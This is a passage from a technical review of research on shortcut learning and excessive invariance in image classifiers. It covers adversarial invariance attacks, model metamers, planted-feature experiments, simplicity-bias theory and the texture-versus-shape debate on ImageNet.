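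In her reading notes on the paper, the machine-learning researcher Amélie Royer objects that fully reversible networks are uncommon in practice, and that it is unclear how the analysis applies to standard convolutional networks. Jacobsen and colleagues' attack on an ordinary ResNet partly addresses this, and they conclude that excessive invariance occurs across types of architecture. Invertibility also isn't an obvious cause of the problem, because an invertible network can leave class information unused only at the last step, while an ordinary network can discard it in any layer. However, the exact demonstration that the unused outputs contain the class exists only for the invertible network.

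### Small changes that alter the class

*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020), which shares two authors with the original paper, limits how far an image may change. Without a limit, the attack is trivial if only the final decision has to stay the same, because any real digit that the network mistakes for an 8 would count as a successful attack on an 8.

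For each of 100 MNIST digits, a program found the closest training image of another class, allowing for small rotations and shifts, and moved the digit towards that image. One version limited how many pixels changed. Another limited the change in each pixel to 0.3 or 0.4, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Forty people labelled the results, and an example counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new digit. In the version that limited the number of changed pixels, successful examples changed about 26 pixels on average.

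The version that changed a few pixels succeeded for 55% of digits. The version with a limit per pixel succeeded for 21% at 0.3 and 37% at 0.4. When one of the researchers drew the changes by hand, the rate at 0.4 rose to 88%. Tramèr and colleagues then took the images that people had relabelled and counted how often various networks agreed with the new label:

| Network | A few pixels changed | Every pixel within 0.3 | Every pixel within 0.4 |
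|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-18 | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| Trained to resist changes of up to 0.3 per pixel | 56% | 0% | 16% |
| Trained to resist changes of limited Euclidean length | 27% | 5% | 19% |

The ordinary network often missed a change of class that people could see, which is better evidence of excessive invariance than matching logits alone. The central claim of a preliminary paper, *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019), was that networks built to resist ordinary adversarial examples did worse.

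This happens because such training requires the same prediction for every image within a chosen distance of a training image. A change of 0.4 per pixel can fade the strokes of a 3 and add those of a 5. Training then rewards the network for classifying the changed image as a 3, even if people would read it as a 5. Plain cross-entropy neither rewards nor penalises the use of redundant features, but this objective favours ignoring the digit's shape.

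Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing a distance measure that avoids this problem, by always placing images of the same class closer together than images of different classes, is as hard as constructing a perfect classifier. They also tested a network with a mathematical guarantee that its answers for 87% of test digits would still match the original labels under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. On the 100 automatically altered digits, the network gave the original label 96% of the time and agreed with people 63% of the time. On the hand-drawn examples, it agreed with people 12% of the time.

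Ordinary test accuracy does not reveal this failure because MNIST digits are centred and straightened, so the test set contains nothing like the altered images. Some features also predict the digit in MNIST without having much to do with its identity. For example, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good indicator of an 8, and it can stay the same when the image changes greatly. Adding rotated and shifted digits to the training data increased agreement with people, though not to the level of the ordinary network.

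### Metamers that people cannot recognise

In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (2023), Feather, Leclerc and colleagues started from random noise rather than from an image of another class. They adjusted the noise until its activations in a chosen layer closely matched those of a natural image. All later layers then also match, and the network makes the same decision for both images. People sorted the resulting images, called model metamers, into 16 categories.

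Across ten image classifiers, people could still recognise metamers from early layers, but those from the last layers often looked like noise. People's accuracy on these fell nearly to the level of guessing, about 6%, while the networks recognised them as well as the original photographs. Two networks that identify spoken words produced the same pattern. Training on images with altered textures, which makes networks rely more on shape, did not make the metamers easier for people to recognise.

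A metamer that looks like noise doesn't meet Tramèr and colleagues' definition, which requires the altered image to have a recognisable class of its own. Such a metamer shows that the network can classify an image without the features people need, but not that it would classify the image the same way if those features pointed to another class.

Other networks generally failed to recognise late-layer metamers from a standard ResNet50, so many of its invariances were peculiar to it. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) extended this result by searching for images that matched several networks at once, which could produce natural-looking, recognisable images even from late layers. Networks trained on the same labels therefore differ in what they ignore. The information argument allows for this because it does not specify which of several redundant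 features a network uses, but neither the labels nor the loss can explain the differences.

The search method also affects how human-like a network appears. In *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?*, Nanda, Majumdar and colleagues (2021) started from noise and adjusted it until its activations matched those of a target image. They then measured how often the result looked more like the target than like the starting noise, mostly using an automatic measure of visual similarity that they checked against human judgements. For standard ImageNet networks, the result looked more like the target in 0% of cases when the search had no further conditions, and in up to 17% when it favoured smooth, natural-looking images.

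Adversarially trained networks, which learn from images altered to make them fail, scored between 42% and 56% in the unrestricted search. They scored between 0% and 14% when the search pushed the result away from the target's appearance. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) uses a different method, which looks for images far from the original that leave a layer's response unchanged, without using gradients. For the late layers of standard networks, other networks recognised the images it found much more accurately than they recognised metamers.

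Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, searched directly for large image changes that leave a correct prediction intact. The procedure lowers the network's loss on the original label while keeping the image at least a fixed distance from the original. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the attacked network stayed at 100% accuracy with almost complete confidence, while a separately trained network correctly classified only 48.5% of the same images. Random noise of the same size reduced the second network's accuracy to about 15%. The evidence from people is weak because only five took part.

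Adversarial training did not reduce the success of Borji's attack, but it made metamers more recognisable in experiments by Feather and colleagues and by Nanda and colleagues. These results are compatible because an attack shows that an extreme case exists, while an unrestricted search gives some idea of what a typical match looks like. Only unrestricted searches are much use for comparing training methods, since a determined attacker succeeds against almost any network.

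### Networks trained with other objectives

If cross-entropy on class labels were the main cause of these invariances, networks trained in other ways should have fewer of them. Feather and colleagues tested four networks trained without class labels. These networks learn to represent different versions of an image similarly, such as two crops of the same photograph. Their late-layer metamers were about as unrecognisable as those of classifiers trained with labels, although some had more recognisable metamers in intermediate layers.

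This rules out class labels as a necessary cause, but it is weaker evidence about cross-entropy. Three of the four networks, SimCLR, MoCo and IPCL, also learn to separate different images. SimCLR and MoCo do so by picking the matching image out of many candidates, and their loss is the cross-entropy of that choice. BYOL is a better test because it minimises a squared distance between representations, without choosing among candidates. Its late-layer metamers were also mostly unrecognisable.

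The same caution applies to CLIP, a network that learns to match photographs with captions. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, use CLIP to show that the problem extends beyond standard supervised training, but CLIP's loss is also a cross-entropy over possible matches. They started with random noise and adjusted the pixels until a network confidently assigned the image to a chosen class, then estimated how many dimensions the resulting images spread over. For CIFAR-10, where images have 3,072 dimensions, they estimated about 3,060 for a standard classifier and 2,650 for CLIP, compared with about ten for real photographs of one class.

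These figures depend partly on the starting point. Random noise already spreads over nearly all dimensions, and very small adjustments to the noise were enough for the standard classifier, so the images stayed close to it. In CLIP, real photographs typically reach a similarity of about 0.3 with a simple caption such as "an image of a cat", but the search found noise-like images that reached 0.6. It could do the same for a caption of random letters.

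Changing the training images can have a large effect even when the loss function stays the same. Adversarial training usually keeps cross-entropy but applies it to altered images. Salvatore and colleagues compared 18 CIFAR-10 classifiers and found that those that best resisted ordinary attacks had a dimension of about 250 instead of 3,060. Tramèr and colleagues also note that it is hard to find images of different classes for which robust networks produce similar logits, even though those networks were worse at detecting small image changes that alter the class.

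Nanda and colleagues obtained their best results on CIFAR-10 by combining SimCLR with adversarially altered images. In the early and middle stages of training, this network matched human perception better than the best adversarially trained classifier with labels. That suggests the objective can matter, at least in combination with the right images. Architecture also mattered. With the same adversarial training, a ResNet18 scored 63% in the unrestricted search, while a VGG16, an older design without connections that skip layers, scored 0.25%. When people judged the images, the ResNet18 scored 96% and the VGG16 39%, although the two networks classified ordinary photographs about equally well.

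## Controlled experiments with several predictive features

Pairs of images with matching logits show that a network ignores some features, but not how well those features predicted the label or whether they would have added any information to the features the network used. Nobody knows this for ordinary photographs, so researchers build datasets with planted features and choose how often each feature matches the label and how often the features agree with each other. They can then break these correlations in the test images to see which feature the network's predictions depend on.

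### Features that each determine the label

Hermann and Lampinen used images that each show one of ten shapes, with one of ten textures and one of ten colours, at a random position and angle. For one set of tests, they paired each value of one feature with a value of another, so that every triangle might be red and every trapezoid orange. Either feature alone then determined the label, while the third varied freely. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 on 4,900 such images, then tried to decode each feature from the upper layers, using images in which the features were unrelated.

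One of the two predictive features was always much easier to decode than the other. In both architectures, colour was easier to decode than shape, and shape was easier to decode than texture, the same order as before training. When colour and shape both predicted every label, colour was almost perfectly decodable from AlexNet's upper layers, but shape was harder to decode from two of those layers than it had been with random weights.

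The argument from mutual information explains why training did not have to strengthen the representation of shape, but not why that representation became weaker. Cross-entropy does not penalise a network for keeping it. The weight decay that Hermann and Lampinen used may have weakened it, or the layers may have lost some information about shape as a side effect of adapting to colour.

Decoding does not show which feature determines the output. *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (Scimeca, Oh and colleagues, 2021) tested which features networks rely on, using DSprites, a collection of simple drawn objects, with colour added. In training, colour, shape, scale and orientation each identified the class. In a simplified version, class 1 might contain only small red squares and class 2 only larger green ellipses. The test images included all combinations of the features, so a network's answer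 for a small green square would show whether it followed colour or size and shape.

A fully connected network and a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, classified nearly every test image by colour. Their accuracy on any other feature was no better than the 33% expected from guessing among three classes. A ResNet-20 also relied mostly on colour, but it used scale, shape and orientation to some extent, in that order. The rankings were stable across ten random initialisations. When the researchers left colour out, scale became the dominant feature.

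As in any cue-conflict test, the network's answers alone can make its preference look more exclusive than it is. Suppose colour adds 3.1 to the score of the class it indicates and shape adds 2.9. The network then follows colour in every conflict, even though shape supplies almost half of the score on the training images.

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) avoided this problem in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* by examining the logits as well as the answers. They shuffled some of the features across the test examples and compared the logit distributions before and after.

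In one dataset, each image consists of a handwritten digit above a small photograph. One class pairs the digit 0 with cars, and the other pairs the digit 1 with trucks. Four standard image classifiers learned to separate the classes perfectly. Shuffling the digits reduced all four to roughly chance performance, while shuffling the photographs had no effect on performance and left the distribution of logits essentially unchanged. Yet GoogLeNet could tell the cars from the trucks 95.4% of the time when trained on the photographs alone.

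That figure also shows that the two halves were not equally useful in practice. The photograph determines the label in principle, but a network trained on 50,000 images can't classify every photograph correctly, while telling a 0 from a 1 is one of the easiest image classification tasks. Complete reliance on the digit is therefore weak evidence about features that are closer in difficulty, such as an animal's shape and texture.

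The same paper defines difficulty more precisely with artificial data. Each input is a list of 50 numbers. One, the linear coordinate, is positive for one class and negative for the other. The remaining 49 are "slab" coordinates, along which the classes alternate in five bands, so separating the classes takes four thresholds instead of one. Every coordinate determines the label by itself.

Fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks all relied on the linear coordinate alone. Shuffling all the slab coordinates at once did not affect how well the networks separated the classes, and it left the logits of a fully connected network essentially unchanged. The slabs were learnable, since networks trained on the same number of examples without the linear coordinate reached 100% accuracy. In related tests with seven-band slabs, Shah and colleagues varied the optimiser, weight decay and size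 of the starting weights, and added dropout, which switches off random units during training. None of these changes made the networks use the slabs.

### What breaks the tie

If each feature determines the label, the training loss does not favour one over another. Scimeca and colleagues demonstrated this by training one network to classify by colour and another to classify by orientation. They then found continuous paths between the two sets of weights along which the training loss stayed near zero on images where the features agreed. Somewhere along each path, the network switched from following one feature to following the other.

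Most networks along the path from the colour network to the orientation network followed colour. Scimeca and colleagues take this as a sign that weight settings relying on colour are far more common, which would make training more likely to end at one. They also randomly perturbed the weights of trained networks, then resumed training on images where the features agreed. Networks that followed colour returned to it even after large perturbations, while those that followed another feature switched to colour once the perturbation was large enough.

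They also estimated each feature's complexity by finding the smallest ResNet-20 that could learn to label the images by it. Colour needed about 1,200 parameters, scale 4,600 and shape 17,600, while even 273,000 were not enough for orientation. This order matches the networks' preferences. However, the estimate depends on training the networks successfully, so it partly measures how easily gradient descent learns a feature. It cannot show whether networks prefer colour because solutions using it are more common or because training finds them faster.

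Random starting weights can also determine which of several equally predictive features a network uses. Shah and colleagues built data in which every coordinate was a five-band slab, and separately initialised networks relied on different coordinates. The training set was deliberately small, and each network classified only about 75% of new examples correctly. Combining the predictions of ten networks raised accuracy by about 20%, because their errors came from different coordinates. This did not help on data with one simple but noisy coordinate, because all the networks had learned that coordinate and made the same mistakes.

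Earlier training also affects which features a network uses. In another experiment, Shah and colleagues blended random weights with those of a network that already used slabs, then trained the result on data that included the linear coordinate. If the slab network contributed less than half of the blend, the final network relied only on the linear coordinate. When training started from the slab network itself, the final network used both features. Shah and colleagues suggest that it learned to use the linear coordinate because its loss was not zero at the start, which left some gradient towards an easy additional feature.

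The data and the loss function were the same for every blend, so the starting weights determined which features the networks ended up using. This is consistent with the loss being the same whichever of these features a network uses.

### A proof that uses the hinge loss

Shah and colleagues also proved that training can ignore a fully predictive feature, using a simplified version of the slab data. Each input has $d$ coordinates. The first equals the label $y$, which is +1 or −1. The second is 0 when $y=-1$ and is either +1 or −1, with equal probability, when $y=+1$. It therefore also determines the label, but needs two thresholds. The rest are random noise. The network has one hidden layer of $k$ units,

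$$f(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{k} v_j \max(0,\, w_j \cdot x),$$

with output weights $v_j$ fixed at $+1/\sqrt{k}$ or $-1/\sqrt{k}$ and small random starting values for the hidden weights $w_j$. The loss is the hinge loss,

$$\ell = \max(0,\, 1 - y f(x)),$$

which falls in a straight line as the margin $y f(x)$ rises to 1 and is exactly zero beyond that.

The theorem says that, given a training set of at least the order of $d^2$ examples, a constant number of gradient steps is enough to make the error on new data very small. With high probability, the weights of every hidden unit then satisfy

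$$|w_{1j}| \approx \frac{2}{\sqrt{k}}, \qquad |w_{2j}| = O\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{dk}\,\log d}\right).$$

The weight on the linear coordinate exceeds the weight on the slab coordinate by a factor that grows at least roughly as $\sqrt{d}$. The slab weights stay close to their random starting values.

The first gradient step shows why. Each example with a margin below 1 pushes weight $w_{ij}$ in proportion to $v_j\, y\, x_i$ if hidden unit $j$ is active. For the linear coordinate, $y x_1$ is always 1, so all examples push in the same direction. For the slab coordinate, $y x_2$ is +1 on half of the positive examples, −1 on the other half and 0 on the negative ones, so the pushes almost cancel. To use the slab, some hidden units would first have to become more active on one side of it than on the other. Before that happens, the linear coordinate brings the margins up to 1 and the gradient disappears.

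Geirhos and colleagues wrote that cross-entropy encourages networks to stop learning once they find a simple predictor. This is exactly true of the hinge loss, because its slope is zero beyond a margin of 1, but only approximately true of cross-entropy. The theorem is therefore evidence against the idea that narrow learning is unique to cross-entropy.

The slope of the cross-entropy loss never reaches zero, so in principle further training could strengthen the slab coordinate. Shah and colleagues' standard experiments don't test this, because they stopped training once the loss fell below 0.01. Morwani and colleagues' theorem suggests that much longer training would not help on data of this kind. The two papers appear to disagree about margins, since Shah and colleagues argue that a large-margin classifier would use both coordinates. But Shah and colleagues measure the margin as the distance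 from a data point to the decision boundary, whereas Morwani and colleagues measure it relative to the size of the network's weights.

### Easier features that are less predictive

When the harder feature predicts the label better than the easy one, relying on it gives a lower loss. Hermann and Lampinen tested this case with inputs of 32 binary digits. Half of each input contained an easy feature that a single linear layer could extract, and the other half contained a hard feature, whether two particular digits differed, which requires nonlinear processing. The hard feature matched the label 90% of the time, and they varied the reliability of the easy one from 50% to 100%. They trained a fully connected network with cross-entropy on 256 examples, then measured its reliance on each feature by making the other uninformative.

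The network preferred the easy feature even when that feature was right only 80% of the time. Decoders could reliably recover the hard feature from the last hidden layer only when the network was using it, and nonlinear decoders did little better than linear ones. When the easy feature was right just 65% of the time, the network learned it first but relied on it less as it learned the hard one.

Shah and colleagues found a stronger preference for the linear coordinate in a larger dataset. They made this coordinate uninformative in 10% of the examples, so it could predict the label at best 95% of the time, and added 49 slab coordinates with seven bands each, every one of which fully predicted the label. For every network, they searched 180 combinations of training settings and kept the best. All the networks still relied only on the linear coordinate and classified about 95% of new examples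 correctly. The training set had 40,000 examples, which was enough for the same networks to learn the slabs when the linear coordinate was absent.

Training accuracy was between 98% and 99.9%, so the networks had fitted most of the examples that the noisy coordinate could not classify, but in a way that didn't generalize to new data. *Don't blame Dataset Shift!* reported the same pattern in linear models.

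Paren (2026) built features from parities in *Sometimes less is more*. Each feature is a string of binary digits, and its value depends on whether a subset of about half the digits contains an odd or even number of ones. Longer strings are harder to learn. In one experiment, five weak features each matched the label 60% of the time, and one strong feature always matched it. Paren trained a fully connected network and a small transformer on 8,000 examples. Both fitted about 99.9% of the training data but had difficulty learning the strong feature if it had 10 or more digits. When the weak features had only two digits each, this difficulty began at 14 digits.

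The information in each kind of feature follows from how the researchers generated the data:

| Data | Easier features | Harder feature | Added by the harder feature (bits) | Added by the easier features (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary digits | one, right 80% of the time | right 90% of the time | 0.36 | 0.10 |
| Noisy linear coordinate and slabs | one, right 95% of the time | always right | 0.10 | 0 |
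| Parities | five, each right 60% of the time | always right | 0.87 | 0 |

In each row, the harder feature adds more to the easier ones than they add to it. If training maximised the mutual information between the label and the representation, networks would have learned the harder feature in all three cases. A preference for easier features therefore does not follow from the bound that Jacobsen and colleagues cite, and must come from how training searches for a solution with limited data.

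The binary-digit experiment has especially little data. Specifying which 2 of 16 digits to compare takes about 7 bits, and using the hard feature as well as the easy one would save about 92 bits over 256 labels, so an ideal compressor would use both. Networks evidently need many more examples to find such a rule than its short description would lead one to expect.

Failure to learn a hard feature also does not prove that an easier one suppressed it. With the same number of examples and no competing features, Paren's fully connected network reliably learned parities of up to 16 digits, so the weak features did make the task harder. But the two-digit weak features, which were the easiest to learn, interfered the least, which is the opposite of what we would expect if easy features interfered mainly by removing the gradient towards harder ones. Longer weak features also add irrelevant digits,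 which a network must learn to ignore and can use to memorise examples. These extra digits may explain more of the difficulty than the loss of gradient does.

### Size, frequency and depth

Hermann and colleagues separately varied a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label, and its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it. Each example starts as two numbers, a core feature and a shortcut, drawn from bell curves whose centres depend on the class. A fixed procedure then maps both numbers to a 100-dimensional input. Scaling up the shortcut's contribution to the input makes this feature more available without changing how well it predicts the label.

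When both features predicted the class correctly 90% of the time, the networks relied more on the more available one. If the difference in availability was large enough, they did so even when that feature was less predictive. In one setting, the shortcut predicted the class correctly 85% of the time and was 64 times as large as the core feature. An optimal classifier for these data would give the core feature about two and a half times the weight of the shortcut. The networks relied on the shortcut much more than an optimal classifier would, and the excess grew with the number of layers.

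Making the core feature harder to extract had a similar effect. When Hermann and colleagues passed it through several layers of a random network before adding it to the input, the networks they trained favoured a shortcut that had not gone through those layers. In all these experiments, they trained on squared error rather than cross-entropy.

Linear models showed little of this bias in these experiments. With two noisy features, squared error has a single best linear solution, and enlarging a feature only reduces the weight it needs. In the earlier toy data, a plain linear model got 80% of its margin from a feature that was twice as large as the other. Both features determined the label there, so many combinations of weights fitted equally well, and the model's choice among them depended on feature size.

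For nonlinear networks, Hermann and colleagues give a theoretical account based on very wide networks with one hidden layer. Let $a_i$ be the size of feature $i$ and $\mu_i$ the distance of each class's centre from the boundary, which is greater for more predictive features. They measure how sensitive the network's function is to rescaling each feature. In a linear network, the two sensitivities are equal whatever the sizes. In a network of rectified linear units, which output zero for negative inputs, the sensitivity to feature 1 is greater exactly when

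$$a_1 \mu_1 > a_2 \mu_2.$$

For features that are right 85% and 90% of the time, $\mu$ is 1.04 and 1.28, so the less predictive one needs to be only 1.24 times as large to dominate. This result gives the direction of the bias but not its strength. The two sensitivities are derivatives that first differ at the ninth order. The proof also approximates the network's response and assumes that each class is tightly clustered.

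The size of a feature in an image can be measured by the number of pixels it occupies. Hermann and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on pictures of a circle and a square whose colours each predicted the class. When the two colours were equally predictive, enlarging one shape made the network rely more on its colour. If one shape was four times as large as the other, its colour could dominate even when it was less predictive.

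The same pattern appeared in Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds. The bird predicted the label 99% of the time. As the background became more predictive, the networks' accuracy on birds against the wrong background fell much faster than an optimal classifier's would. Enlarging the bird, or removing patches or colour from the background, made the networks rely more on the bird. This evidence is useful because neither feature predicted the label perfectly and the objects came from real photographs, although the combinations were artificial.

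A feature can also be prominent because most training examples contain it. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, analysed this case for a linear network trained with squared error on clustered data. Most examples belong to clusters in which the shortcut indicates the right label, and a few belong to clusters in which it does not. If the cluster centres $\mu_k$ are at right angles and all clusters have the same variance $\sigma^2$, the size of the trained network's weight along the direction of cluster $k$ is

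$$|w_k| = \frac{\pi_k \|\mu_k\|}{\sigma^2 + \pi_k \|\mu_k\|^2},$$

where $\pi_k$ is the cluster's share of the data. Take centres at distance 1 from the origin, one cluster with 47.5% of the examples and another with 2.5%. If the standard deviation $\sigma$ is 0.2, the weights are 0.92 and 0.38. If it is 0.01, they are both close to 1. Rare examples therefore have less influence than common ones only when the clusters are spread out.

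In this model, the bias is a property of the best linear solution and does not depend on the path of training. Minimising the loss favours the common clusters because a linear network cannot fit every example exactly. The cause is different in Jacobsen and colleagues' argument, which concerns features that a network can ignore without increasing the loss.

Lim and colleagues also studied cross-entropy with spectral decoupling, the penalty on scores from *Gradient Starvation*. As the penalty becomes very strong, the relative weights of the features approach those that squared error produces. Adding the penalty to squared error does not change the relative weights. A preference for large margins is therefore not the only source of shortcut learning, at least in linear networks. The decision boundaries followed the same pattern in their experiments with a small nonlinear network on four clusters.

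### Several features learned together

The networks that ignored the harder feature completely were trained on features that differed greatly in difficulty, as in most of these studies. When the features were closer in difficulty, networks often learned more than one. Marty and colleagues found that networks used both candidate features near the dataset size at which they switched from one to the other, and Scimeca and colleagues' ResNet-20 learned something about all four features of the drawn objects.

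Hermann and Lampinen also trained image classifiers with one feature that determined the label and a second that matched it less reliably. The second feature was redundant however often it matched, so the argument from mutual information gives no reason to learn it. Training mostly left the second feature as decodable as before or made it less so, and the change was about the same over a wide range of correlations. But when the two features matched 90% of the time, the second became slightly easier to decode than before training, probably because both features lower the loss early in training, before the network has fully learned the more reliable one.

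Paren's experiment with two features gives the clearest case of networks overcoming an initial preference. One parity feature had 8 digits and was right 85% of the time. The other varied in length from 6 to 12 digits and in accuracy from 50% to 100%. Whenever the more predictive feature was wrong, the other was wrong too, so using both could not improve accuracy. With 80,000 or more training examples, both the fully connected network and the transformer learned to use the more predictive feature in every combination of length and accuracy.

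This result came from longer training as well as more data, because Paren increased the transformer's training steps in proportion to the number of examples. With a fixed number of steps, a larger dataset slowed the transformer's learning so much that a smaller one gave better results. A network may therefore fail to use a feature because its training was too short.

These results differ from those of Shah and colleagues, whose networks kept relying on a noisy linear coordinate despite having enough data to learn the alternatives. The relative difficulty of the features probably matters. Paren's two features were parities of similar length, whereas Shah's slabs needed six thresholds and the linear coordinate only one. Paren's 8-digit feature was also wrong in 15% of examples, so more of the training examples required the better feature. Shah's noisy coordinate was wrong in only 5%, few enough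 for the networks to memorise most of them.

Adversarial training can also lead networks to combine features. Shah and colleagues created data with ten five-band slabs and ten seven-band slabs, and trained networks to resist small changes to the input. The networks learned to use several of the simpler five-band slabs, which made them more robust, but still used none of the seven-band ones. When the researchers required more robustness than the five-band slabs could provide, training failed and accuracy fell to 50%.

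Scimeca and colleagues repeated their test of equally predictive features on photographs of faces, choosing training images in which age, gender and ethnicity each determined the class. The networks relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age. No feature dominated as colour had in the drawings, and none of the three could account for the networks' perfect accuracy on images where all three indicated the same class. The researchers concluded that the networks were probably also using an unlabelled feature.

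## Which features classifiers of natural images rely on

Many of the networks trained on planted features relied on one of them and ignored others that predicted the label just as well. Photographs are harder to study because nobody chose their features, and probably no single feature identifies the class perfectly. For several years, the main evidence that classifiers of photographs also rely on only a few of the available features came from tests on images whose texture and shape indicated different classes.

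### Texture against shape

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) created 1,280 images with conflicting shape and texture cues, such as a cat's shape with an elephant's skin. They made the images with style transfer, which repaints one picture with the texture of another, and took the shapes and textures from 16 everyday categories. They then showed the images to people and to networks. Among the answers that named either the shape or the texture, they calculated the share that named the shape.

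People chose the shape in 95.9% of these answers. ResNet-50 chose it in 22.1%, VGG-16 in 17.2% and AlexNet in 42.9%. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that networks trained on ImageNet recognise objects mainly by texture. A common view at the time was that convolutional networks combine edges into parts and parts into whole shapes.

Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, altered a ResNet-50 to process each small square of an image separately. The resulting network, BagNet, scores every square for every class and averages the scores, so the arrangement of the squares has no effect. With squares 33 pixels wide in images 224 pixels wide, the correct class was among the five highest-scoring classes for 87.6% of photographs, compared with 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50.

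Brendel and Bethge argue that ImageNet doesn't force a network to learn how the parts of an object fit together, because local features are enough for the task. The paper by Jacobsen and colleagues, which Bethge co-wrote, gives a similar explanation. Still, the BagNet's error rate of 12.4% is well above the ordinary network's 7.1%, so features wider than 33 pixels do seem to add usable information.

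In the BagNet paper, Brendel and Bethge suggest that networks use "a large number of relatively weak and local statistical regularities", which also doesn't fit the description of narrow learning as reliance on a few highly predictive features. The BagNets often identified the tench, a large fish, by fingers in front of a greenish background, because people hold the fish up for the camera. VGG-16 seemed to work in much the same way, since its accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4% when the local patterns in images were scrambled. Deeper networks responded more to combinations of distant parts.

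To test whether ResNet-50 could learn shape, Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the label. A BagNet with 9-pixel squares reached 70.0% on the original photographs but 10.0% on the repainted ones. When a ResNet-50 trained on the repainted images was tested on the conflicting images, 81% of its answers matched the shape. This is consistent with the information argument, since removing texture increases the information that shape adds.

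### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues object to inferring which features a classifier relies on from its preference between conflicting cues. They also found faults in the images. Style transfer spreads the texture over the background as well as the object, so texture covers more of the image than shape does. The textures also include colours and pieces of outline. Human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have encouraged them to choose the shape.

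Their alternative weakens one cue at a time in 800 ordinary photographs from the same 16 categories. Shuffling the patches of a 3×3 grid disrupts an object's overall shape, and a 6×6 grid also disrupts its local shape. Twenty people saw each picture for a fifth of a second. The table gives the accuracy that remained, as a share of accuracy on the original photographs:

| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
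|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| MobileNetV3 (small convolutional network) | 80% | 22% | 76% | 86% |
| EfficientNet (convolutional) | 87% | 24% | 89% | 99% |
| ConvNeXtV2 (newer convolutional) | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| ViT (transformer) | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
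| DeiT (transformer) | 94% | 73% | 93% | 97% |
| CLIP (transformer trained on captions) | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

Disrupting local shape reduced performance the most, both for every network and for people. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape and are not inherently biased towards texture, and that modern training can greatly reduce their reliance on local shape.

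These results also suggest that the loss alone doesn't determine how much a classifier relies on local shape. MobileNetV3 and DeiT were both trained with ordinary cross-entropy, but when local shape was disrupted, MobileNetV3 kept 22% of its accuracy and DeiT kept 73%. The modern recipe for ResNet-50 uses a different loss, binary cross-entropy, which treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question. But it also uses longer training and more heavily altered images, and ConvNeXtV2 did about as well with ordinary cross-entropy.

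Shuffling patches also creates sharp lines where the patches meet. As a control, Burgert and colleagues copied the lines from an 8×8 shuffle onto intact photographs. The lines alone reduced the basic ResNet-50 to 54% of its accuracy and the modern one to 55%, while real shuffling reduced them to 7% and 34%. So the lines explain part of the drop in accuracy but not the gap between the two networks. Some of that gap may arise because shuffled images are more like the modern network's training images, since modern training often erases patches of an image or pastes in patches from another.

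The conflict with the BagNet results is smaller than it appears. A 6×6 grid cuts a photograph into patches about 37 pixels wide, so only about 3% of all possible 33-pixel squares lie within a single patch, and shuffling the patches would disturb nearly everything a BagNet uses. A 3×3 grid would leave about 44% of the squares intact. A network that depends on small local features should therefore do much worse on the finer grid, as the basic ResNet-50 did. Whether those features count as texture or local shape depends partly on the definition. Geirhos and colleagues, for example, count a picture full of bottles as a texture, although each bottle has a shape.

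Texture also matters more when a network has to distinguish all 1,000 ImageNet classes. On that task, the average class kept 62% of its accuracy when Burgert and colleagues smoothed the texture and 24% when they disrupted local shape. Local shape mattered more than texture for 88% of classes. Zebras, spider's webs and guacamole were among the classes that depended unusually little on local shape.

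The features a classifier relies on also depend strongly on the kind of image. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on five datasets each of ordinary, medical and satellite images. With ordinary photographs, disrupting shape did the most damage. Medical classifiers generally depended more on colour, except on chest X-rays, which have no colour. Satellite classifiers depended most on texture, which suits classes such as fields and residential areas. For satellite classifiers, pretraining on ImageNet reduced the damage from removing texture or colour by up to 20% and increased the damage from disrupting shape by up to 7%. The architecture was the same throughout, and 13 of the 15 datasets used ordinary cross-entropy, so these differences must come mostly from the data.

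### Newer tests and newer models

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, point out that a ratio of shape to texture preference does not show how well a network uses either cue. A network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80% and 20%. Many of the original conflicting images are also hard to recognise. When networks could choose among all ImageNet classes, they identified the shape in 4% of those images and the texture in 21%.

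Kim and colleagues built a set of 6,000 images that each present a clear shape or a clear texture, and scored networks by how high they ranked the correct class. The corresponding figures for these images are 46% and 63%. On a scale where 0.5 means no preference, ResNet-50's preference for texture was 0.49, compared with 0.77 on the original images. Across 32 versions of ResNet-50 with different training, the more accurate ones tended to be better at recognising both shapes and textures. If shape and texture were fully redundant in ImageNet, using both would not improve accuracy, although better training could also improve both skills independently. The test measures what a network can do with an isolated cue, which may differ from what it relies on when both are present.

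In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) isolated the arrangement of parts. They generated pairs of pictures in which the same 16 square patches form, say, a wolf in one picture and an elephant in the other. A model scores a point only if it recognises both. With nine categories, guessing succeeds about 1% of the time, and BagNets did little better.

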